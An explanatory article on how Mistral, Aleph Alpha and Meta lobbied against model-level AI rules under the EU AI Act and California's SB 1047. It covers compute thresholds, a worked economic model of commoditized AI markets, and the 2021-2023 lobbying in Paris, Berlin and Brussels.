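# How Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta lobbied against regulating AI models

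## What it means to regulate a model instead of its uses

A general AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a letter, write software or sort job applications. A government that wants to limit the harm such models do can regulate the models themselves or their uses. A model-level rule binds the model's developer, whatever anyone later uses the model for. An application-level rule covers one use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and binds whoever builds or runs the system for that use. Between 2023 and 2026, the developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta opposed model-level rules proposed in Europe or the United States, and most often asked lawmakers to regulate uses instead.

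Mistral is a Paris company that launched in 2023 and publishes many of its models for others to download. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, developed language models for German companies and public authorities. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere under Cohere's name, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. From 2023 it released the Llama models, which outsiders could download for free.

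Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied on the EU's AI Act, mainly through the French and German governments. Of the three companies, only Meta took a leading part in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at the most expensive models.

In 2023, European negotiators used the term "foundation models" for large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The final Act calls roughly the same thing "general-purpose AI models". Most of the Act concerns applications, and the duties on model developers fill one chapter. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, still describes the law as a set of rules about specific uses of AI.

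### From a training run to a hiring decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer trains a language model on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer can sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to its servers and get text back, or publish the parameters, also called weights, as a file that anyone may download. A software company (the builder) uses the model to make a tool that reads CVs and ranks the candidates. An employer buys the tool and uses it to help decide whom to interview.

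Real chains are often longer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) also includes the hubs and cloud services that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and Amazon Bedrock, and the app stores that distribute finished products. But the AI Act places most of its duties on the three parties in the example. Under Article 3, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the builder is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is a deployer.

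A model-level rule applies to the developer when it first makes the model available in the EU, even if nobody ever builds a hiring tool on it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer is responsible whether it releases the model through an API, a download, a cloud service or a physical copy. If it uploads the model to somebody else's hub, the developer is still the provider, rather than the hub.

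An application-level rule applies to the company that builds a tool and the employer that uses it, and only because of what the tool does. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The same 30-billion-parameter model could run three tools that the European Commission's published examples for recruiters treat differently. A tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk even if the recruiter may override it. One that only schedules interviews is exempt, and one that helps an applicant polish a CV is outside the high-risk category.

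According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the builder of the ranking tool has to manage risks continuously, use relevant and representative data, write technical documentation and make the system record logs. Under Article 26, the employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. The employer's duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

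The two kinds of rule overlap in places. Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's builder on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. So a rule about applications can also place obligations on the model's developer through a contract. Under the same article, an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs takes on the duties of a provider, because it has changed the purpose of a general system to a high-risk one.

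Neither kind of rule covers everything that can go wrong. If the builder tunes its tool on the records of an employer that has rarely hired women, the model's developer could not have foreseen the result, even with thorough testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that builders and deployers can see the context better, while developers have more expertise and resources. It also argues that some safeguards work better inside the model, such as those that stop it from reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise every builder must create an overlapping safeguard. Some misuse also involves no regulated application. A person who uses a downloaded model at home to plan a crime has put no product on the market, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

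### The duties a model-level rule can contain

"Regulating the model" can mean anything from paperwork to paying damages. The main possibilities are these:

- The developer keeps a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, and gives builders enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Act pairs this with a duty to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
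- It evaluates the model for serious risks and reduces those it finds. The work includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It secures the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and intrusion.
- It reports serious incidents to a regulator. In the AI Act these include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.
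- It is liable for harm, so that victims or the state can take it to court.

Article 53 of the Act requires documentation and a training summary for general-purpose models, with a partial exception for open-source ones. Article 55 requires risk evaluation, security and incident reports only for systemic-risk models, the upper tier. Liability for damages falls under other law, such as the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which counts software as a product. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue developers.

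The items on this list burden developers to very different degrees. A technical file takes staff time, mostly spent documenting facts the developer already has. A serious evaluation needs specialists, and its results may delay a release. Liability has no obvious limit, and it may be the most worrying item for a developer if thousands of strangers adapt its model. Someone can therefore object to one duty without objecting to the others, although companies and politicians often argued about "regulating models" as if it were a single proposal.

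Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Models that anyone can download

The power to order a recall is hard to use on open-weight models, whose parameters others can download, run and alter. In the example, 30 billion parameters at two bytes each make a file of about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without any connection to the developer.

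If the builder of the hiring tool uses an API instead, every CV passes through the developer's servers. The developer can keep records, refuse a request, cut off a customer or replace a faulty model overnight, though it will not catch all misuse this way. It can do none of this with a downloaded model, because the builder's computers send nothing back. Customers often want to keep their data from the developer. Mistral advertises that organizations can build on its technology without exposing their data to any outsider, which must include Mistral itself.

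The Act's definitions for AI systems distinguish withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer of open weights can withdraw a model by deleting the file from its own page and asking the hubs to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Anyone who holds a copy can post it again or train it further, including to remove refusals that the developer trained into it. The developer's licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer must first find out about the breach and then go to court. A recall order from the Commission would therefore take effect almost at once on a model behind an API, but on published weights it would do little more than close the official download.

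Releasing a model's weights changes what a model-level rule can achieve. The European Commission expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which it interprets as starting with the main training run and continuing after release. A developer that has released the weights can keep studying its own copy, but it learns of incidents only when outsiders report them, and it cannot fix copies others have already downloaded. It can therefore do little about risk after release. Supporters of model-level rules can cite this as a reason to require testing before the weights are released, while developers of open models can cite it to argue that no law should hold them responsible for what they can no longer see or change.

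An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source under the Act. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models below the upper tier from keeping a technical file and informing those who build on the models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require companies above a certain number of users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licences have had such a clause, set at 700 million monthly users.

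### Measuring a model by its training

A law that puts heavier duties on the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. They could use tests of ability instead, but these go out of date quickly, and a developer can't run them until it has a model to test. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

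For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer performs about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

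For the model in the example:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP takes about a million chip-hours, or a thousand chips running for six weeks.

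The Commission treats training computation above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language, or images or video from text, is general-purpose. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and SB 1047 started at 10^26 and also had a cost test. The model in the example is therefore general-purpose but uses less than a fifth of the computation needed for the EU's upper tier. With the same training text, it would need about 170 billion parameters to reach that tier.

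The builder of the hiring tool is far below all of these thresholds. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which here is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the whole model further on 100 million tokens of CVs and job descriptions would take about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/100,000 of the original computation. Builders who adapt models in the ordinary way are therefore still subject to the application-level rules but not the model-level ones.

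A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance. They have to reserve the chips before they start, so the Act can require them to notify the Commission before training ends. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%.

Computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, though, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. In its worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP, at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The guidelines exclude a system that only transcribes speech, even if it passes 10^23 FLOP, because it isn't general-purpose in any useful sense.

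Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. The small model's developer doesn't have to count the computation that trained the large one, so the small model could fall well below 10^25 FLOP and still do much of what the large one does. The Commission can still place such a model in the upper tier by its own decision, but it then has to judge the model's abilities or impact, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

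## Why a firm that expects cheap, interchangeable models would resist such rules

If a small developer can train its model on the answers of a larger developer's model, the larger developer won't keep its lead for long. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that AI companies copy and absorb each other's innovations within months. Economists call it commoditization when competing products become interchangeable, so that customers choose by price, the price falls towards cost and margins shrink.

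The expectation that models will become cheap and interchangeable is one possible explanation for the lobbying. A developer that expects to sell a commodity can't count on raising its prices to cover the cost of a new law, so it would rather lawmakers put the duties on someone else, such as a company that builds a hiring tool. The strength of this reason depends on how large the compliance cost is compared with the developer's other costs.

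### A fixed cost in a market of identical models

Suppose that n developers sell identical models by the token, and that the price P falls in a straight line as total sales Q rise:

P = a − bQ

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the amount by which each extra unit sold lowers the price. Serving one unit costs a developer c. Each developer also pays a fixed cost K to train the model and comply with model-level rules. Compliance is part of the fixed cost because a technical file or a round of adversarial testing costs about the same for ten customers as for ten million.

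Let each developer sell q units. One more unit earns it P − c, but also lowers the price by b on the q units it already sells. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

P − c = bq

Since Q = nq, the demand line then gives the margin and the sales of each developer:

P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1)

q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1))

Multiplying the two gives what a developer has left after its running costs, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New developers enter as long as this sum exceeds K. Entry stops when the two are equal, which means that

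n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bK)

Because K is under a square root, a 1% rise in K lowers n + 1 by about 0.5%, and a 20% rise lowers it by about 9%. The size of the drop therefore depends on how large compliance costs are relative to existing fixed costs. A hypothetical compliance bill of €10 million adds 10% to the fixed costs of a developer that spends €100 million, but only 1% for one that spends €1 billion.

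Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company started in 2023 with about fifteen people and was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The same duty would have been a much heavier burden for Mistral when it lobbied in 2023 than it is now that the company has to comply.

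The calculation follows the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 assumed that sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. This assumption suits AI developers because they have to reserve chips well before they sell any tokens. If developers of identical models competed on price alone, two would be enough to push the price down to c, and neither would recover its training costs, so only one could survive whatever the law required.

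To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose nobody buys at €13 per million tokens, each trillion tokens sold lowers the price by €0.04, and serving a million tokens costs €1.

| Developers | Price per million tokens | Left after running costs, per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €4.00 | €225 million |
| 4 | €3.40 | €144 million |
| 5 | €3.00 | €100 million |
| 6 | €2.71 | €73 million |

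If each developer has €75 million in training and other fixed costs, the market can support only five developers, each making a profit of €25 million. A rule that costs each developer €15 million cuts that profit to €10 million, but all five stay in business and the price doesn't change. A rule that costs each developer €30 million raises fixed costs to €105 million, more than the €100 million each of the five earns before fixed costs. One developer leaves, and customers then pay €3.40.

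The four remaining developers then make €39 million each, more than they made before the rule. So even in a commodity market, a developer has reason to fight a costly rule only if it thinks it may be the one to leave, or if it looks only a year or two ahead. The exit may also take a while, because a developer that has already trained its model can't recover the training money. It will keep selling that model and drop out when it has to pay for the next one.

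### Unequal developers and exempt ones

Real developers aren't the same size. Suppose that one of the five spends €0.20 per million tokens to run its models, while the other four spend €1.20. The price is still €3 per million tokens. The efficient developer sells 70 trillion tokens and has €196 million left after running costs, while each of the others sells 45 trillion and has €81 million left.

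With fixed costs of €75 million, the smaller developers make only €6 million each. The €15 million rule, which five equal developers could afford, leaves each of the four smaller ones with a €9 million loss. Once one leaves the market, the price rises to €3.36 and the large developer's profit rises from €121 million to about €160 million, even after paying for compliance. This is also why critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading labs of wanting it.

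A threshold that exempts the smaller developers removes the problem, at least in this example. The large developer pays its €15 million and stays in the market. The price remains €3, because a fixed cost doesn't change how many tokens it is worth selling. A start-up below the threshold could even favour such a rule.

A firm below the compute threshold might still object if it planned to cross it soon, since its costs would then jump all at once. The threshold also depends on the compute used in training rather than the developer's income, so a rich company with a modest model is exempt while a start-up that has put all its money into one very large model is not.

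### What Meta stands to lose

Compliance costs alone should hardly matter to Meta. Its advertising business takes in $59.36 billion a quarter, according to PPC Land, or about $27 million an hour. A compliance bill of $10 million would equal about 22 minutes of that revenue. In the example, Meta would be the large developer, which benefits when a costly rule pushes out a smaller one.

But Meta uses models to power platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, and selling models isn't its main business. Expensive models therefore raise its costs, whether Meta or another company makes them.

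The programmer Joel Spolsky described the general strategy in his 2002 blog essay *Strategy Letter V*. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other goes up, so a company gains when competition pushes the price of its product's complements as low as possible. Spolsky's best example is Microsoft, which licensed its operating system to every maker of IBM-compatible computers. The makers undercut one another until computers were cheap, and each computer sold needed a copy of Microsoft's software. Similarly, Netscape gave away its web browser because it hoped to make its money on servers.

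By this reasoning, Meta benefits from cheap AI because it lets people make more posts and businesses make more advertisements, and Meta earns money when both appear on its platforms. A free Llama model also limits what OpenAI or Google can charge for one of similar quality. As Fortune (2025) reported, Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2024 letter on open-source AI that Meta's business doesn't depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama doesn't hurt its revenue the way releasing a model would hurt a closed provider's.

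If this is right, Meta loses from a model-level rule even when its own compliance costs are trivial. In the example with five equal developers, one developer's exit raised the price of tokens by 13%. That increase would hurt any company whose main business uses tokens or benefits from their use, and Meta's does both.

However, a strategy that an outsider infers from a company's interests may never have existed inside the company. Spolsky acknowledges this about Netscape, whose managers he suspects had no plan at all. Meta's conduct doesn't fit perfectly either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta mixed open and proprietary releases in the year before August 2026. A company that wanted to make models worthless as products would have had no reason to hold any back.

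Zuckerberg's 2026 essay promises free versions for billions of people, which fits an expectation of cheap, interchangeable models, but it also promises an auction in which users can pay for more computing power. PPC Land noticed that the essay never uses the word "advertising". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, a critic of Meta, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, open or not. Meta has not described its interest that way.

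Liability is a separate worry for Meta, and it would exist even if models stayed expensive. Suppose people run a million copies of an open-weight model, many of them altered, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to $100 million of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. A developer that sells access through an API could cover its share by adding a small charge to every sale, but one that gives the weights away collects nothing per copy, so its exposure grows with the model's popularity while its income from the model does not.

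The developer's share of the bill for any damage would depend on how the law treats copies that others have altered. A large company can budget for an evaluation team but not easily for this liability, and it is also a more attractive defendant than a small one.

### What the executives said about the market

Commoditization can explain the lobbying only if the companies expected it when they lobbied. The evidence that they did is much stronger for 2024 and later than for 2023.

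In February 2023, Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder and then chief executive, said that many strong companies didn't want to depend on Microsoft or Google (BeBeez, 2024, reposted from Sifted). He evidently thought that customers would care whose model they bought. Aleph Alpha also advertised its commitment to "European values", including regulatory compliance, according to *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024). Because the company sold compliance, its product wasn't a commodity, and a strict law might even have made it more valuable.

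By the autumn of 2024 Andrulis had changed his mind. He told Bergen that having a European language model was no longer enough for a business and didn't justify the investment, citing the consolidation of the field and the expensive computing race that followed. At a Sifted conference in October he said that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips made no economic sense as a business model. *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft* (Hersey, 2024) reported him saying the same week that nobody yet had a working business model for building large language models. He argued that the technology giants could continue anyway because they built models to strengthen their existing businesses and didn't need a return on the models themselves.

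This resembles the market in the calculation, except that some sellers don't have to recover their fixed costs. If giants take four of the five places and stay whatever happens, one place is left for an independent developer, and any developer that a compliance cost pushes out will be independent. So Andrulis's view of the market gives a small company a better reason to fear model-level rules than interchangeable models alone would. But he expressed it almost a year after the 2023 negotiations.

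In a January 2026 episode of the Big Technology Podcast titled *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* (2026), Mensch said that some competitors were investing billions in assets that lose value quickly "because those are commodities", as quoted by the consultancy Global Advisors (2026).

Four months later, Mensch sounded more confident about margins when he testified under oath to the parliamentary inquiry. Mistral earns money from a platform on which AI agents carry out tasks, from applications it builds with large companies, and from licences and services for customers who run its software on their own machines. It also hosts models and charges by the token. For one model, it charged €1 per million tokens that a customer sends and €3 per million that the model generates. Mensch said a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year and can bring in about $20 billion, a gross margin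 of around 50%. He called AI the high-margin part of cloud computing, and described older cloud services, such as databases and virtual machines, as commodities with very low margins.

The two statements can both be true, because a company with a healthy gross margin can still make a thin profit if training is expensive enough. In the worked example with five equal developers, each keeps €2 of every €3 after running costs, a gross margin of 67%, but spends three quarters of that €2 on fixed costs. Mensch told the inquiry that training costs a great deal and that the hosting margin has to help pay for it. He was also asking the French state to steer public spending towards European AI, which gave him a reason to present it as a worthwhile business. Still, his testimony counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which Mistral opposed the rules because its product earned almost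 nothing.

Mensch also told the inquiry that Mistral released its first model openly to decentralize the market and displace established companies. Much as Netscape did, Mistral gives away something close to what its competitors sell and earns money from the services around it. Fortune (2025) noted that Mistral had also released several closed models, which drew criticism in 2024.

A company that expects to earn its money from applications may still prefer rules on applications to rules on models. Application rules cover only some uses and put part of the work on the customer, while a model rule applies to the model behind every sale. But the same reasoning would favour model rules for a company that mostly builds hiring tools or medical software, so expecting models to be cheap isn't enough to determine which kind of rule a company should support.

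Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded Mistral and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. In May 2026 he told the same inquiry that cloud and data-centre companies capture most of the value in AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). That would leave little for the companies that develop models. But he was arguing that Europe needs its own cloud industry, and he did not connect this point to the AI Act.

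None of these remarks links low margins to the case against model-level rules. When the executives argued about policy, they gave other reasons:

- Mensch's case against regulating models rested on the neutrality of technology, which people can use for good or bad purposes. He made it in a December 2023 interview that the investment firm a16z later republished, in Midha, Mensch and Ermon (2024).
- A policy playbook for Europe by Mistral AI asks for faster procedures for talent, capital and compliance, and complains of fragmentation.
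- Zuckerberg's 2026 essay opposes any policy that delays American models by even a month, because a lead of two months is "incredibly valuable".

Zuckerberg's reason is nearly the opposite of the low-margin argument. If a short lead is worth that much, customers must care which model they get, at least until the other models catch up. None of these three texts explicitly argues that margins on models are too thin to cover the cost of regulation. Observers infer that motive from what the executives said about their businesses elsewhere.

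### Rival explanations

If commoditization is the main cause, opposition should weaken as training budgets grow and compliance becomes a smaller share of them. The companies should also object much more to expensive evaluations than to paperwork. Several other explanations fit a good deal of the same behaviour, and they lead to different expectations:

- Mistral and Meta release open weights. A company with this concern should object most to liability and to duties that continue after release, and should relent if the law exempts open models. It should make no difference whether models are cheap or expensive.
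- They are behind the leaders. Fortune (2026) judged in August that Mistral's models weren't competitive with the best American ones, and FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) said the same of early results for its newer model, Large 4. Nolan suggested that Meta returned to open source partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short. A company that is behind can't afford delays, but it should welcome a rule that covers only the most capable models, because that would apply to its rivals first.
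- Governments wanted national champions. Andrulis met Germany's chancellor often and appeared with its economy minister to promote AI made in Europe, according to Bergen. Cédric O told the inquiry that regulation always comes too late and that Europe has to build companies able to compete with the American ones. On this explanation the governments had their own reasons to resist, and would have done so even if their companies could easily pay.
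- Companies dislike regulation in general. In that case their support for application-level rules was a debating position, and they should have tried to weaken or delay those rules too once they came close to taking effect.

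## The campaign in Paris, Berlin and Brussels, 2021 to November 2023

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 gave developers of general-purpose models little to object to. It banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones and left most others alone. The developer of a general-purpose model had hardly any duties until somebody gave the model a high-risk purpose. For more than a year, lawmakers argued mainly about which uses belonged on the list, and whether companies could check their own compliance or needed an outside reviewer.

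### How general models got into the text

An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each first adopts its own version. The Council adopted its version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This version extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to "general-purpose AI systems", but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply. A developer could also avoid the duties by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, reported in *Byte by byte* that the postponement followed heavy pressure from large technology companies. The companies wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that deploy models.

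In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, proposed to treat any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have included ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that many activities with no risk at all would end up in the high-risk category. The Parliament then dropped the automatic high-risk label and wrote a separate article for foundation models, Article 28b, which it adopted with the rest of its position on 14 June 2023.

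Under Article 28b, the developer of a foundation model would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- train only on data whose sources it had examined for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, for example with the help of independent experts;
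- measure and limit the energy and other resources the model used;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to disclose that AI had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

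The article covered models released under open-source licences and had no compute threshold, so a start-up's first small model would have come with the same duties as OpenAI's largest. A company like Mistral therefore had a stronger financial reason to fight this version of the law than any other.

Researchers at Stanford University compared the leading developers' practices with the Parliament's draft and found that most fell well short of its requirements. The companies rarely disclosed enough about their data, their computation or how people used their models, and many scored especially badly on copyright and energy. Developers already have much of this information, so their unwillingness to disclose it explains the gap as much as the cost of complying does.

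### The open letter of June 2023

About two weeks after the Parliament's vote, some 150 executives, investors and researchers published an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and the Parliament. They complained that the new version would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases" and expose developers to disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, but they didn't estimate the costs. They warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would pull their money out of European models.

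The signatories accepted some rules for models. They wrote that a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before new models come out "must be enforced", and the first and last of these apply to the models themselves. But they objected to writing the details into law. They wanted the Act to state broad principles, and a new EU body of experts to work out the rest in dialogue with business and adapt it as risks appeared. They also wanted a common framework with the United States. Their position was closer to asking for lighter rules that regulators could settle later than to asking lawmakers to regulate uses instead of models.

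Corporate Europe Observatory names three people as the letter's initiators: Cédric O, a former French minister; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia. Many other signatories ran companies that would mostly buy AI, such as Carrefour, Heineken, Danone and Renault. Mensch signed for Mistral with his two scientific co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. O signed as a former secretary of state, with no mention of Mistral. According to the Assemblée nationale record of his 2026 hearing, he had been a co-founder and shareholder of the company since April through his consultancy, Nopeunteo.

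One signatory, Yann LeCun, was then Meta's chief AI scientist and listed both Meta and New York University as his institutions. His signature did not commit the company, but Meta was also lobbying for changes to the bill in its own name.

Nobody signed for Aleph Alpha, but the chief executive and the chairman of the German AI Association signed, as did a former president of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. Aleph Alpha belonged to both associations, according to its August 2023 entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2023).

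### Cédric O and Mistral's access in Paris

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that, while still in office, he told a technology conference in New York that he wanted more regulation of AI, even if that meant a European framework different from the American one. Within months of joining Mistral, which started on 28 April 2023, he wrote that the rules for foundation models were "counterproductive" and in effect prohibited European language models.

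Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the French parliamentary inquiry, put this apparent change of mind to him in May 2026. O answered under oath that his positions hadn't changed at all. He said the provisions he had publicly criticized came into the text in September 2023, when he was no longer a minister. He traced them to an open letter on AI risk associated with Elon Musk, and said the Commission had rushed to regulate large models after it appeared. He also said he still wanted strict rules for risky uses, including AI for children, although such rules would be bad for business at his new company, which sells AI education products to parents.

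This is partly true. In early 2022 the main text under discussion regulated uses of AI, so a minister could ask for more regulation without wanting any rules on models. But O's chronology is wrong. The Council had extended duties to general-purpose systems before Musk's letter appeared in March 2023, and the letter O helped start in June already attacked the Parliament's rules for foundation models. That letter also asked for a common framework with the Americans, which he had been ready to give up a year earlier.

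The French ethics authority for public office, HATVP, had limited what O could do after leaving the government. A former minister needs its opinion before taking paid work in a company during the next three years. O wanted to set up a consultancy, and in HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) the authority allowed it on several conditions:

- Until 20 May 2025 he could not lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or do any work for them.
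- He could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or former ministerial staff still in public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.
- He could not advise or invest in a company if, as a minister in the preceding three years, he had supervised it, contracted with it or given an opinion on its contracts or operations.

The authority also suggested that he consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake in the digital sector.

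The condition on O's shareholdings was narrower than the ban on owning shares in technology companies that Corporate Europe Observatory described. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so he can't have supervised it or dealt with its contracts as a minister. HATVP did find such a link with the IT company Atos. In its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), it refused to let him join the Atos board because his department had given advice on state grants to the company. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, his Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million.

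The ban on lobbying is a more serious question because it was in force the whole time O advised Mistral. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) imposed similar limits when it let him join the strategic council of a technical college. The talks on the AI Act broke down three days later. But the ban concerned French ministries, ministers and their staff. It did not mention the EU institutions or stop O from publishing letters and articles. He and Mensch also sat with people from Meta and Google on a generative AI committee set up by the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, where O could advise the government at its own request.

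In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the bill, PYMNTS reported. In February 2026 the deputy Philippe Latombe asked Jean Maïa, the president of the ethics authority, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company. Latombe did not name O, but the description fits him. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce the conditions it sets. He said that a new inspection plan should help, but did not say that anyone had broken the conditions.

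Mistral did not depend on O for access. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, a little over two months after the company was created. President Macron also hosted Mistral and another French AI start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the dinner strongly influenced the French position on the Act. Polu's post is good evidence that Macron listened to the start-ups, but the quoted words do not identify the announcement, which could just as easily have been about public money for AI as about the Act.

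Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that he and his co-founders started Mistral to resist an emerging oligopoly. From that point of view, a rule that only large companies can afford to follow protects the companies Mistral was set up to challenge.

### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers and state secretaries from June to November 2023. The politicians included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the cabinet invited Andrulis to its retreat at Meseberg, a government guest house north of Berlin, where he met the entire government.

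Aleph Alpha disclosed its lobbying in a register entry from the same month, which lists the EU AI Act among the legislative projects it worked on and shows that its own employees did the lobbying. The company described this work as informing members of parliament, officials and ministers about technological developments, especially in AI.

LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, obtained lobby papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that lawmakers should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Eulerpool, a financial website, reported more specifically that the company wanted safety filters at the application level. This position is slightly surprising, since the company advertised its compliance with European rules and might have gained from a strict law. Either it doubted that customers would pay extra for a compliant model, or it expected the duties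 to cost more than it would gain.

The German government took up the argument, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It also had its own reasons to side with a German AI company. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings began, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because AI was getting so much media attention. Habeck said publicly that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. At the government's digital summit in Jena, he and Wissing stressed AI's potential and warned against losing sight of the opportunities.

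Most of the evidence about access to officials in Paris and Berlin comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and a French partner, the Observatoire des Multinationales. All three campaign against corporate influence on politics, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants lawmakers to shut out large technology companies as they have shut out tobacco companies. The meetings are probably the most reliable part of their account, since a ministry or company could easily correct a wrong date or name. Their claims about what the meetings achieved need more caution, because an official who met Aleph Alpha may already have agreed with it.

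### What the American companies asked for

Neither start-up invented the argument for regulating applications. OpenAI had made it to the EU just before it released ChatGPT. In March 2023, a month before Mistral existed, Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI and Microsoft were then selling access to some of the most advanced closed models. Because they made the same argument as Mistral, which gave its models away, the argument alone is weak evidence of whether any of them expected models to become cheap and interchangeable.

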